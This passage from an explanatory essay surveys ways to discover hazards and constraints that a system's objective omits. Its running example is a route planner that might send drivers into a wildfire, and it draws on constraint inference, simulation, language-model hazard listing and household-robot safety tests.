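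This check is necessary because the simulator can't run a field it doesn't have. But if the model added a field for a fire, the validator would reject that too. Designers could save the rejected fields and read them. Most would probably be nonsense, but a few might be things the simulator should include.

A simulator can also include fire and still fail to reveal the danger. If its programmers add flames to the back road but leave the traffic unchanged, the planner takes the main road because it is still faster, and the test passes. To reveal the problem, the simulator also has to model how people fleeing the fire change the traffic.

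Designers can partly get around this by simulating an effect without specifying its cause. They could set the back road to 22 minutes and the main road to 55, then ask a fire captain what might have happened. Assisted reward design wouldn't propose this environment if every candidate reward counted only minutes, since all of them would favor the back road. The designer would have to choose it another way, such as by looking for the trips that save the most time.

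### Adding the missing feature

Once someone has noticed the fire, the designer has to add it to the reward function. The method by He and Dragan allows this at any stage. Suppose the designer has written five reward functions with six weights each and now adds a seventh feature for smoke. The computer measures the smoke in each of the five original environments and recalculates the probabilities for all seven weights.

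If none of those environments contained smoke, the earlier designs provide no evidence about the new weight, just as Alice's maps provided none about lava. The weight is then very uncertain, so the next environment the computer proposes will probably contain smoke. Adding one feature can therefore lead to a series of useful questions, such as how much smoke is too much and whether smoke matters when the driver is trying to escape.

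A system may also encounter a new feature after deployment. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes a method that groups the environments an agent encounters into batches and asks a person about each batch. The agent plans cautiously until it has the answers. In a small grid world, the agent adapted quickly to new features. But the method assumes that the agent's sensors can measure the new feature and that the agent's first encounter with it isn't fatal.

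*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) has a language model suggest the missing feature and write the code to measure it.

### Where new environments come from

The older methods mostly rearranged a short list of objects. Generated video has since made it much easier to put something new into a driving simulator. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator that produces the camera and lidar (laser distance) readings its cars would receive. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a large and varied set of videos, so it can show events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. The examples include a tornado, a raging fire and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

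Two months later, a Waymo in San Antonio drove into a flood. It is unclear whether the company had simulated deep water on a fast road before then. To catch this failure in simulation, someone has to test the right kind of flood, and the simulated water has to behave like real water. Waymo's announcement describes what the cameras and lidar would register, but not whether the simulated water can carry a car away.

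An engineer can add a fire to Waymo's simulator by typing a description, but has to think of fire first. The simulator can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation, which may be more useful for finding a variable that the objective leaves out. Dashcam video of an evacuation would show the smoke, the empty side streets and the police cordon even if no one at Waymo had thought of them.

Accident records are another source. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) gives a language model the written summary and diagram of a crash, and the model turns them into a scene for a simulator. The model has to write in a restricted language, which keeps it from inventing details, but a real detail may also be lost if the language has no term for it. As with the rejected fields, a designer could have the model list everything in the report it could not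 express.

Language models can also write dangerous scenes from a short description. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a model drafts each scene in formal logic, and other software checks the draft and works out how each vehicle must move. Of the 204 scenes that the software accepted, 203 were valid. The driving data could represent 16 of the pre-crash situations listed by the U.S. vehicle safety regulator, and the method produced valid scenes for 11 of them. A planner trained on these scenes failed less often in critical situations. This is good evidence that automatic generation works for known types of crash, but a hazard missing from the regulator's list wouldn't affect the 11 out of 16 result.

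Realism may also conflict with rarity. *AnchorDrive* (2026) has a language model steer a car into a dangerous situation, then uses a second model to make the movements more like recorded driving. This makes sense for an ordinary near miss, but people fleeing a fire may drive on the wrong side of the road or abandon their cars in it, and a model of normal traffic could remove such behavior.

It is hard to know how much any of these generators leaves out. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a generator steered toward danger may keep producing the same few kinds of rare event. It also notes that the field still has no standard way to measure how many kinds a generator covers.

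### Tests for software agents

Researchers now generate tests in similar ways for software agents, which are language models that can send emails, move money or change files. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) starts from an agent's own instructions, tools and field of work. A language model uses these to write ordinary tasks, and a second stage makes the tasks harder by changing what the tools return. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) starts from a fixed classification of risks, and a language model expands seven complete examples of each type of risk into 100 candidate scenarios. Changing what a tool returns is a good way to test how an agent handles a missing value, but either method could miss a hazard that its starting material omits.

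In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to measure what existing tests miss. A language model first generates sequences of actions an agent could take with its tools, and ways each sequence might go wrong. For example, the agent might look up a recipient's account number, wait while the number goes out of date, and then send the money. The model then writes different users and situations for each sequence.

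To decide whether a test is really new, they turn an existing set of tests into a short list of safety rules that together prevent every unsafe action in that set. They then give the agent all these rules and run the new test. If the agent still does something unsafe, the test counts as uncovered. Across three existing sets of tests and 12 simulated workplaces, more than 20% of the new tests were uncovered.

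This figure probably overstates the number of missing rules. An agent can also fail a test because it doesn't follow a rule it has, and the main experiment used small models that newer ones have since surpassed. Another language model judged what was unsafe, and it could miss the same problems as the model that wrote the tests.

The definition of a new test is still useful outside software. Suppose a robotaxi company has a rule to stay off fast roads during flood alerts. A simulated storm on a different fast road tests the same rule again, but a burst water main is a new test because the car can follow the rule and still drive into the water. The company could use this definition to sort thousands of generated scenes and have people look first at those where its existing rules don't prevent the failure.

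Chen and colleagues don't claim that their tests are complete, since there is no limit to the possible unsafe situations. Their method found more uncovered cases as they generated more tests, but it builds each test from the tools the agent already has. If an agent that schedules delivery trucks has no tool for checking evacuation orders, a test is unlikely to reveal that the agent should have checked them. A tester could ask an experienced dispatcher what they look up before sending out a truck and compare the answer with the agent's list of tools.

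## Inferring constraints from what people do

A dispatcher may forget to mention something they check before sending out a truck, but the trucks' routes still reflect it. If local drivers keep taking a 31-minute highway route when a canyon road would take 18, either they are making a mistake or they care about something besides travel time. A designer with a record of their trips can look for a constraint that would explain the choice, even if no driver has ever stated it.

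### Finding the road that people avoid

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It needs a known objective, a model of the available routes and a set of recorded trips. It assumes that people tend to choose routes that score well, but not perfectly:

P(route) = exp(score of the route) / *Z*

*Z* is the total of exp(score) over all permitted routes. Forbidding a road removes some routes from *Z*, so the remaining routes become more likely. For a road network, the algorithm works as follows:

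1. Predict how often people would use each road if they cared only about the known objective.
2. Set aside every road that appears in a recorded trip, because a constraint can't forbid something the drivers did.
3. Of the remaining roads, forbid the one with the highest predicted use. This makes the recorded trips as likely as any single constraint can.
4. Update the predictions and repeat, until another constraint would barely improve the match.

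Suppose there is also a 60-minute road around a lake, and a route's score is minus its travel time divided by 10. The designer has records of 20 trips, all taken on the highway on dry, windy days.

| Route | Minutes | Predicted share | Predicted share without the canyon | Recorded share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canyon | 18 | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Highway | 31 | 21% | 95% | 100% |
| Lake | 60 | 1% | 5% | 0% |

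With all three routes open, the chance that 20 drivers would all take the highway is about 3 in 100 trillion. If the canyon is forbidden, the chance rises to 34%, while forbidding the lake road instead would hardly change the original figure. The algorithm therefore infers that the canyon is forbidden.

To decide when to stop, the algorithm uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictions are from the record. In this example, the divergence equals −ln(predicted share of the highway). Forbidding the canyon lowers it from 1.55 to 0.05. Forbidding the lake road as well would lower it by only another 0.05, less than the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments, so the algorithm stops.

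Without such a limit, the best explanation would always be that everything the drivers didn't do was forbidden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another safeguard, a penalty that grows with the number of constraints.

The algorithm can flag the canyon road even if its model contains only roads and travel times. This is an advantage over searching a simulator that doesn't model fire. But the result is a rule about one road, and the designer still has to find out why people avoid it.

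The algorithm can also miss a constraint on something people had little reason to do. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, agents crossed a grid from left to right and could not move diagonally up and to the left. They would almost never have made that move anyway, so the algorithm didn't identify the rule. A planner could run into the same problem when it starts serving a new destination, because the old trips provide little evidence about the roads that lead there.

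In one test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry based their predictions on recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle, but also flagged three squares of floor that were not part of it.

A more serious limitation for rare hazards is that every recorded trip has to obey the constraint. If one driver takes the canyon road, the algorithm can no longer infer that the road is off limits. The example works only because the designer selected dry, windy days. A record of the whole year would include many safe trips through the canyon, and someone who didn't know that wind mattered would have no reason to separate out the windy days. They could run the algorithm on each day's trips, then look for what the days when no one took the canyon road had in common.

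### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

A robot's joints can take on endless combinations of positions, so a computer can't check them one by one as it can a list of roads. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) built on Scobee and Sastry's method and gave its name to a family of methods that usually represent the constraint with a neural network. A program first learns the best-scoring behavior that the current constraint allows. Training then adjusts the constraint to penalize things the program does but the human experts don't, and these steps repeat.

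The inferred constraint may not be the one the experts had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who avoids hitting a tree. They prove that, under ideal conditions, the method learns every state from which a collision is inevitable, such as being ten feet from the tree at high speed, rather than just the tree's location. A careful driver stays out of all these states, so we can't distinguish them from the collision itself using the driver's record.

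This is useful in a fire because a planner should avoid a stretch of canyon where a car can't turn around, even before the flames reach it. But the learned constraint depends on the vehicle. In Qadri and colleagues' simulations, a less agile car produced a larger forbidden area around the same obstacle. A constraint learned from long trucks might therefore keep cars off roads where they could easily turn around. The paper suggests learning from several kinds of vehicle and forbidding only the states that all of them avoid.

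Many of these methods also need examples of unsafe behavior, or let the program explore until it produces some. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by generating the unsafe examples in simulation:

1. Learn from the experts' records how the system responds to each action.
2. Take a short stretch of an expert's behavior and simulate random variations of it.
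3. Keep the variations that score better than what the expert did, counting their likely later consequences.
4. Train the network to treat these as violations.

If the expert chose the best permitted behavior, anything that scores better must break a constraint. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the forbidden areas the new method learned and the true ones averaged 0.707 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier method averaged 0.425, even though it also had records that could include violations. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than the earlier method.

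Designers could also show the experts the variations from step 3 and ask why they didn't take these shortcuts. The answers may reveal a variable that the objective leaves out. Asking would also expose safe shortcuts that nobody had noticed.

Results with human demonstrations are less consistent. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded people steering simulated robots with a keyboard, and gave each method 40 demonstrations per task. The people never broke a safety constraint. This is how some of the methods did on a task that involved navigating around several obstacles:

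| Method | Safety cost | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human demonstrators | 0 | 11.4 |
| Learner with no constraint | 49.2 | 27.5 |
| Inverse constrained reinforcement learning | 62.6 | 23.2 |
| Version that tracks its uncertainty | 63.0 | 21.9 |
| Papadopoulos and Vouros's method | 34.2 | 5.3 |

Two established methods did worse on safety than a learner that ignored constraints. With different settings, inverse constrained reinforcement learning lowered the average cost to 42.8, but its results varied widely and it earned no reward. On a task where the robot only had to stay within a boundary, the version that tracks uncertainty reduced the cost from 392 to 5, compared with 29 for the new method. A method that finds one kind of constraint may therefore not find another.

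Papadopoulos and Vouros's method also doesn't produce a constraint that a designer could read. It makes the robot cautious about situations unlike those in the demonstrations. This may prevent harm, but it doesn't show which variable to add to the objective.

### The unbroken vase

The way people arrange their surroundings is also evidence of what they want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) describe Alice, who asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

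Their algorithm considers different preferences that Alice might have. For each, it calculates how likely she would be to leave the room as the robot finds it:

P(room | preferences) = sum of P(history | preferences) over all histories that end with the room in this state

It then selects the preferences that make the present state most likely. An intact vase is evidence that Alice wants to keep it intact. A carpet is little evidence of whether she likes walking on carpets, because the carpet would look the same either way.

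Inferring constraints this way can work better than penalizing all change. In another test, Alice had used one of two batteries to keep a toy train running. The robot inferred that she wanted the train to run and didn't mind using up batteries, so it put in the second one when necessary. Robots with a general penalty for changing their surroundings let the train stop when their instructions mentioned only the door.

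The algorithm fails when the vase is far from Alice's usual path. She would never have broken it, whatever her preferences, so the robot can't infer anything about them from the intact vase. The robot then breaks the vase on the way to its own goal, while robots that penalize change go around it. When the algorithm wasn't told where Alice had started, its calculations included histories in which she could have broken the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

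The original algorithm has to consider every possible history, which is practical only in very small simulated worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) instead samples likely histories by simulating backward from the present state.

For route planning, the roads themselves might hold such evidence. A county that has put a steel gate at the entrance to a canyon road probably has a reason to close the road sometimes, even if the last fire was before anyone started recording trips. A designer could look for gates, warning sirens and unusually wide turning places, and ask the county why it built them.

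But some things people need don't result from anything they did. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of human action, so their algorithm would not infer that people want it.

### When the record holds no detour

The far-away vase illustrates the main weakness of all these methods for rare hazards. If no demonstrator encountered the hazard, the record contains no detour around it. On the 999 ordinary days of the invented commute, drivers do exactly what the planner's objective predicts, so an algorithm has no deviation from which to infer a constraint.

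A single fire could add thousands of detours to the record, because everyone nearby has to leave, but these detours all come from one event. A million trips in a county that hasn't had a fire would contain no detours around one, so a designer should count the fires in the record as well as the trips.

Another difficulty is that most quiet roads are quiet for ordinary reasons. *MapFuse* (Stanojevic, Abbar and colleagues, 2018) studied location records from about 400 vehicles in Doha, Qatar. The vehicles had driven 175 times the total length of the road network but used only about 48% of its segments. An unused road could be closed, or it could be a side street that no driver in the fleet needed.

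To tell whether an unused road was closed, Stanojevic and colleagues looked for unused roads that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places. People would be expected to use such roads if they were open, so the approach is similar to Scobee and Sastry's comparison. The method found a handful of closed roads. It also flagged one direction of travel around several roundabouts, because the map wrongly showed them as two-way. This is encouraging evidence that a gap in traffic can reveal something nobody had set out to look for.

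For roads that closed while they were collecting data, they used a different rule, treating a road as closed once the time since the last vehicle exceeded 40 times the average gap between vehicles. If one of the fleet's vehicles normally passes every minute, this takes 40 minutes, but if one passes every 12 hours, it takes 20 days. The rule could have detected the collapsed bridge in Hickory if the bridge had carried regular traffic beforehand, but it is far too slow for most fires. HERE, a mapping company, reports that a method it developed with RMIT University detected blocked roads around a stadium in Eindhoven during construction.

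People also avoid roads out of habit or ignorance. If a new road opens and local drivers haven't heard of it, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm may infer that it is forbidden. Zhang and colleagues' proof has the same weakness, because it assumes that the expert would have taken any better route that was allowed. Navigation apps make this worse. If most drivers follow an app that never recommends a certain road, a new planner that learns from their trips could mistake the app's omission for a safety constraint.

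The algorithm can also miss a hazard because drivers don't know about it. They will cross a weak bridge, and one safe crossing is enough to keep the algorithm from forbidding it. A designer should therefore give more weight to trips by people who know the area and drive the same kind of vehicle.

People avoid some things only out of personal taste. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the constraints that all demonstrators share from each demonstrator's preferences. This should help when one driver avoids the canyon because she dislikes bends and another takes it for the view, but it would not help if every driver had the same bad habit.

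Designers can also request the demonstrations they lack. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses starting points and destinations for which an expert's route would reduce uncertainty about a constraint. A designer could ask a local driver to plan a trip between two towns where the quickest route runs through the canyon. The driver can do this safely on paper. But unless the designer specifies the conditions, the driver will probably plan for an ordinary day and choose the canyon route.

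### What an empty road means

A planner can also learn from what people are doing at the moment. Suppose the probability that a road is under evacuation is 0.001. The road is unusually empty with probability 0.9 during an evacuation and 0.01 otherwise. Bayes' rule gives

P(evacuation | empty) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

Seeing the road empty therefore raises the probability of an evacuation from 0.1% to about 8%. In 10,000 checks, about 10 would be during an evacuation, and the road would be empty in 9 of those. It would also be empty in about 100 of the other 9,990 checks, so 9 of the 109 checks that found an empty road would be during an evacuation.

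A planner that minimizes travel time treats the same empty road as a way to save time. Suppose the road saves 10 minutes but has a 0.1% chance of leading into an evacuation zone. Taking it is worth the risk unless entering the zone is at least as bad as losing 10,000 minutes, or about a week. If the chance is 8%, that threshold drops to about two hours. Most drivers would surely rather lose two hours than drive into a wildfire, so for them the road isn't worth taking at 8%.

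More evidence can make the conclusion much stronger. Suppose the roads out of the area are also unusually crowded, which happens with probability 0.8 during an evacuation and 0.02 otherwise. If the two signs are independent once we know whether there is an evacuation, the probability of an evacuation rises to about 78%. The planner could calculate this from the traffic data it already uses to estimate travel times.

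Whether a road is unusually empty depends on the time of day. If a road is empty half the time at 3 a.m., finding it empty then raises the probability of an evacuation to only about 0.2%.

This works only if evacuation is one of the explanations the planner considers. Suppose it considers only two, an ordinary day and a big football match that keeps everyone at home. The probability of a match is 0.03. The road is empty with probability 0.3 during a match and 0.001 on an ordinary day. If the road is empty, the planner assigns a 90% probability to a match and sends the driver in. More traffic data cannot raise the probability of an evacuation, because evacuation is not among the planner's explanations.

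The designer could add a general explanation, that people are avoiding the road for a reason that isn't on the planner's list. If this had the same probabilities as the evacuation, an empty road would raise its probability to about 8% too, which might be enough to keep the driver out. But someone would have to guess those probabilities, and the explanation wouldn't show which way was safe. It would be most useful as a prompt to investigate. A map editor could call the county about some of the 109 empty roads and add any new cause to the list.

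## Asking language models what is missing

A designer can question a language model before anyone builds the route planner, while a map editor can call the county about an empty road only once the planner is running. The model's training text includes accident reports, fire codes, local news and complaints about navigation apps, far more than any designer could read. That text covers both evacuations and route planners, so a model may connect what a fire captain knows with what an engineer knows.

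Designers can ask a language model to list hazards for a system they describe, have it interview them about the system, or let it do the task and rely on it to notice any constraints they left out. The first two methods can produce a written constraint that people can check, while the third requires the model to notice the constraint every time it matters.

### Listing hazards for a described system

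A designer who asks for everything that could go wrong with a navigation app will probably get server failures, privacy leaks and distracted drivers. Narrower questions about the system's own objective and inputs should work better:

1. Write down the objective, every input and its source, and every action the system can take.
2. For each input, ask when it could be accurate but misleading. For each action, ask when it would cause harm.
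3. For each answer, ask for the chain of events, including the place and the conditions.
4. Repeat the questions in new conversations, with different wording and more than one model.
5. Merge the duplicates, then mark the hazards that the objective has no variable for and those that would improve its score.
6. Show the marked hazards to someone who knows the place.

The questions in step 2 come from STPA, a hazard analysis that examines each instruction a controller can give. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe free software that uses language models to carry out parts of this analysis. They tested it on real analyses that engineers and researchers had built, and report high accuracy. However, agreement with a finished analysis can't show whether a model finds what the engineers missed.

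*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, based on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. All of them concern one malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that nobody asked for. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, received details such as the road layout, weather and speeds, and had to describe the accident that could follow, say who was at risk, and rate the risk.

With three worked examples in the prompt, every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for describing how the accident would happen. Another language model scored the answers by comparing them with the engineers' versions, and its scores agreed closely with those of certified safety engineers. In one case, the engineers described a car accelerating on a downhill road toward a vehicle 33 meters ahead, while the tested model described a rear-end collision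 on a straight urban road. The model's accident is plausible but omits the slope and the distance, which affect whether the driver can stop in time. The paper's summary of this scenario doesn't mention a slope either, so the models may have lost some points for details they weren't given.

The models were also poor at rating risk. The best scored 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and every risk class counts equally. A few fixed rules about speeds, weather and road users scored 0.171, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the share of risky cases that the models put in the lowest risk class rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Newer models may do better, but a designer who shortens a long list by deleting the items a model rates as minor could easily delete a deadly one.

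### Repeated runs and shared blind spots

A model's answers can also change from one run to the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of answering all four variants correctly four times in a row averaged 85.8%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%. The exam includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so errors on ordinary questions are probably rarer.

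This inconsistency does less damage to a hazard list than to an agent, because a hazard has to appear on the list only once. If a model names a hazard in a fraction *r* of its runs, and the runs are independent, then

chance of seeing the hazard at least once in *n* runs = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If each run has a 30% chance of revealing the hazard (*r* = 0.3), five independent runs have an 83% chance of revealing it at least once. An agent, however, has to notice the hazard on every occasion. If it independently notices 98% of the time, its chance of noticing on all 100 of 100 occasions is only 13%.

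More runs don't help if *r* is zero. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, questions that a model got wrong on all six tries caused about half the shortfall on the strict measure. Switching models may not help either. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found a similar pattern when models and experts criticized research papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to name the same limitations as each other, while the experts generally named different, complementary ones. Five models may therefore add less to a hazard list than five people would.

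Models can miss the same hazards because they learn from the same records. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) generates possible accidents from voluntary aviation incident reports. It warns that such reports favor hazards that people noticed and survived, so they under-represent catastrophes. It also judges whether a generated accident is realistic by comparing it with past events, but acknowledges that a plausible accident may not resemble any of them. A designer who filtered a list of hazards this way could remove those that nobody has recorded.

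The designer's description can also pass a blind spot on to the model. If it presents traffic speed as a measure of how good a road is, the model may list only reasons the speed data could be wrong and omit reasons speed could be a poor measure. Designers can reduce this risk by also supplying documents they didn't write, such as the county's evacuation plan.

People who see the model's list first may stop looking for other hazards themselves. For *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), one copy of a model wrote accident scenarios and another sorted them into types. The paper cautions that such help can skew which scenarios people consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage. Sorting makes a long list readable, but a broad type such as "bad traffic data" could hide an evacuated road. A reviewer should read a few of the original scenarios in each type, especially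 the odd ones.

People should probably write their own list before they see the model's. *HARNESS* (2025), a project sponsored by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, uses roughly this order. An expert submits a plan for dangerous work, and the system returns a report meant to help experts find hazards they overlooked. The project's demonstration doesn't show how many real hazards these reports add to the ones experts had already found.

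A model that names evacuated roads as a hazard today may only be repeating news coverage of the 2017 Los Angeles fires. A tester could check whether it can name a hazard that nobody has written about by using incidents that happened after its training data ends. The tester would describe the system as it was the day before the incident and count how many runs name the circumstance that caused the trouble. One candidate is the November 2026 incident in which a robotaxi blocked one of the last usable lanes on a flooded San Francisco street. The tester should also record how far down the list the answer appears, since a designer may not read the whole list.

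### Interviewing the designer

A model can also ask the questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, developed a simple procedure for this:

1. Give the model a description of the task and the conversation so far.
2. Have it ask one question that is informative but easy to answer.
3. Let the person answer in their own words, and repeat.
4. Have the model use the conversation to predict the person's decisions in new cases, and compare the predictions with what the person decides.

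They tried three kinds of question. For a route planner, a yes-or-no question might be whether an empty road can ever be a bad sign, and an open question might be when a local driver would ignore the fastest route. For the third kind, the model makes up an edge case for the person to judge, such as a road that saves ten minutes but runs through a neighborhood under an evacuation order.

Asking a designer about edge cases seems to be the most useful way to find a missing variable. An open question brings out only what the designer already thinks of, while an edge case can introduce a situation they hadn't considered, such as an evacuation. Even a designer who has never seen an evacuation can say that the planner shouldn't send a driver into one.

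In the experiment, GPT-4 interviewed some of the 388 participants for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when stealing bread is ethical, or which email addresses a website should accept. The others either labeled examples or wrote a paragraph about their preferences. The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and yes-or-no questions did so in all three subjects, though not every difference was statistically significant. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing.

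One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted an address ending in .edu. A program that enforced the written rule would have rejected addresses the participant wanted to allow. Designers should test a safety rule on a few concrete cases before they trust it.

GPT-4 is out of date, and more recent studies have tested interviews about software requirements. In *LLMREI* (2025), Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang report on 33 simulated interviews in which a chatbot made about as many mistakes as human interviewers and drew out a large share of the requirements. In *ReqElicitGym* (2026), model interviewers were moderately good at drawing out unstated requirements about a program's content and how people interact with it, but almost all of them drew out less than 1% of those about visual style. Missing a style requirement is rarely dangerous, but an interviewer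 could overlook emergency conditions just as completely.

Models left to chat freely often begin with generic questions. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) tries to correct this by basing the structure of the questions on how experienced interviewers work. Similarly, a designer could require at least one edge case for each of the planner's inputs.

Models can also work from existing interviews. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) had a model read transcripts and infer requirements that nobody had stated, linking each one to the passage behind it. Domain experts thought that on average 75% of these requirements could usefully automate work or save time. This is good evidence that the suggestions were relevant, but it doesn't show how many requirements the model missed, and none of it concerns safety. A designer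 could still use the links to go back to a fire captain and ask what a passing remark meant.

### Leaving the constraint for the model to notice

Designers could skip the list and the interview if a model reliably supplied unstated constraints while it worked. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested this with 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, leaving some out of each prompt. Models often met requirements the prompt didn't mention, but inconsistently, and a model update was more likely to break these than requirements the prompt stated. Putting every requirement into one prompt worsened performance, so a designer can't simply paste in a list of 200 hazards.

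*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents on 48 tasks, such as setting the access permissions of a directory. It made the goal, the context or the constraints vague, or removed them. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, each worked with four programs for managing their tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the constraints were vague or missing, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73 points, so a designer who checked only task completion would hardly have noticed the problem.

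Some of those violations were unavoidable, because the test enforced rules that nobody had told the agent. The result is better evidence about the consequences of leaving out a constraint than about the agents' judgment. The agents could ask for clarification, but Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would mostly have helped them finish more work, without preventing most of the violations. An agent presumably has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect exists.

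The question about walking or driving to a car wash shows how a model can give a constraint too little weight. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues varied the distance and measured how strongly seven open models favored walking. The car has to be there whatever the distance, so a model that treated this as a constraint would always favor driving. Six of the models favored walking at short range and switched to driving only between 200 meters and 3 kilometers, so a short enough distance outweighed the need for the car.

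Telling models to think harder helped little. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, and one of the prompts told the model to list the conditions its goal required. Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable improvement, and it was small. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a prompt that got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the car wash question correctly 100 times out of 100. Inside the longer prompts of a real product, the same instructions produced correct answers only 0% to 30% of the time. A designer should therefore test such instructions in the finished system.

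### Naming a hazard and acting on it

Experiments with simulated household robots compare what a model says about a hazard with what it does. Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, put hazards into kitchen scenes, such as a phone in the sink where a robot was about to wash a knife. They asked one copy of each model whether the scene contained a hazard, and had another copy choose the robot's next action. These are some of the results when the models also received a written description of the scene:

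| Model | Hazards named when asked | Hazards corrected during the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2% | 19.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8% | 12.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0% | 7.0% |

The gap appeared even though the robot's prompt included an example of removing a different kind of hazard. A general inability to plan doesn't explain it, since Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action on 80.7% of the steps without a hazard. But the comparison may somewhat overstate the gap. The test accepted only one correction for each hazard, and nearly all the models also reported hazards in more than half of the safe scenes, so some of their correct answers may have come from over-reporting hazards.

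Torres-Fonseca and colleagues then had one copy of the model watch for hazards and warn the copy that was acting. With this monitor, Qwen 3 VL 32B corrected 32.5% of hazards, up from 19.7%. It corrected far more cases of appliance misuse, but the share of fire hazards it corrected fell from 71.2% to 43.7%. Designers who add a safety monitor should therefore check the results for each type of hazard, because the overall rate can improve even as the model gets worse at handling the deadliest type.

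Longer tasks give a model more chances to fail. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in simulated homes with about 12 hazards each. Gemini 3 Pro recognized 99.2% of unsafe actions when asked about them one at a time, but only 78% of its full plans were both safe and successful. The other models stayed below 65%. Accumulated errors explain part of this gap, since a model that handled each of 12 hazards correctly 99.2% of the time would avoid all of them in only about 91% of plans, if its errors were independent. The rest may come from failed tasks or from focusing less on safety while planning.

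### Whether better models will close the gap

One can argue that these results will soon be out of date, because capable models will supply most unstated constraints themselves. Models already beat lawyers at predicting hidden contract terms in Arbel and Hoffman's study. Most of the household and software tests used models that newer ones have replaced, and progress can be fast. On the strictest measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore not a limit on what models can do now.

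But a newer or larger model isn't always better at this. In the phone tasks that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter designed, GPT-5 met every unstated requirement in 44.9% of scenarios, while its successor GPT-5.1 did so in only 20.5%. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) compared 23 models and found that the open ones scored between 38% and 57% for safety awareness, despite a 200-fold range in size. Better planning had removed other kinds of failure from the five models that were best at making workable plans, so nearly all their remaining failures were safety failures.

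A designer can also learn little from a high safety test score about which constraints a model will supply. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 safety tests for agents and found that most never state the requirements they check, so a designer can't tell from the score whether the requirements included evacuation orders.

The evidence supports relying on current models for familiar constraints when an occasional mistake is tolerable. It is much weaker for rare catastrophes, where the model has seen few examples and one mistake may be fatal. In about 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model missed a changed detail and either answered a well-known version of the question or accepted a false premise. A model could make the same error about a road that looks ordinary except for an evacuation order.

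Designers get more from a language model by asking it before deployment what the objective leaves out, when one good answer in ten runs is enough and a person can check it. They can then write the constraint down and test the agent on pairs of trips that differ only in whether the canyon is burning. If the agent takes the highway on both trips, it may be avoiding canyons whether or not there is a fire.

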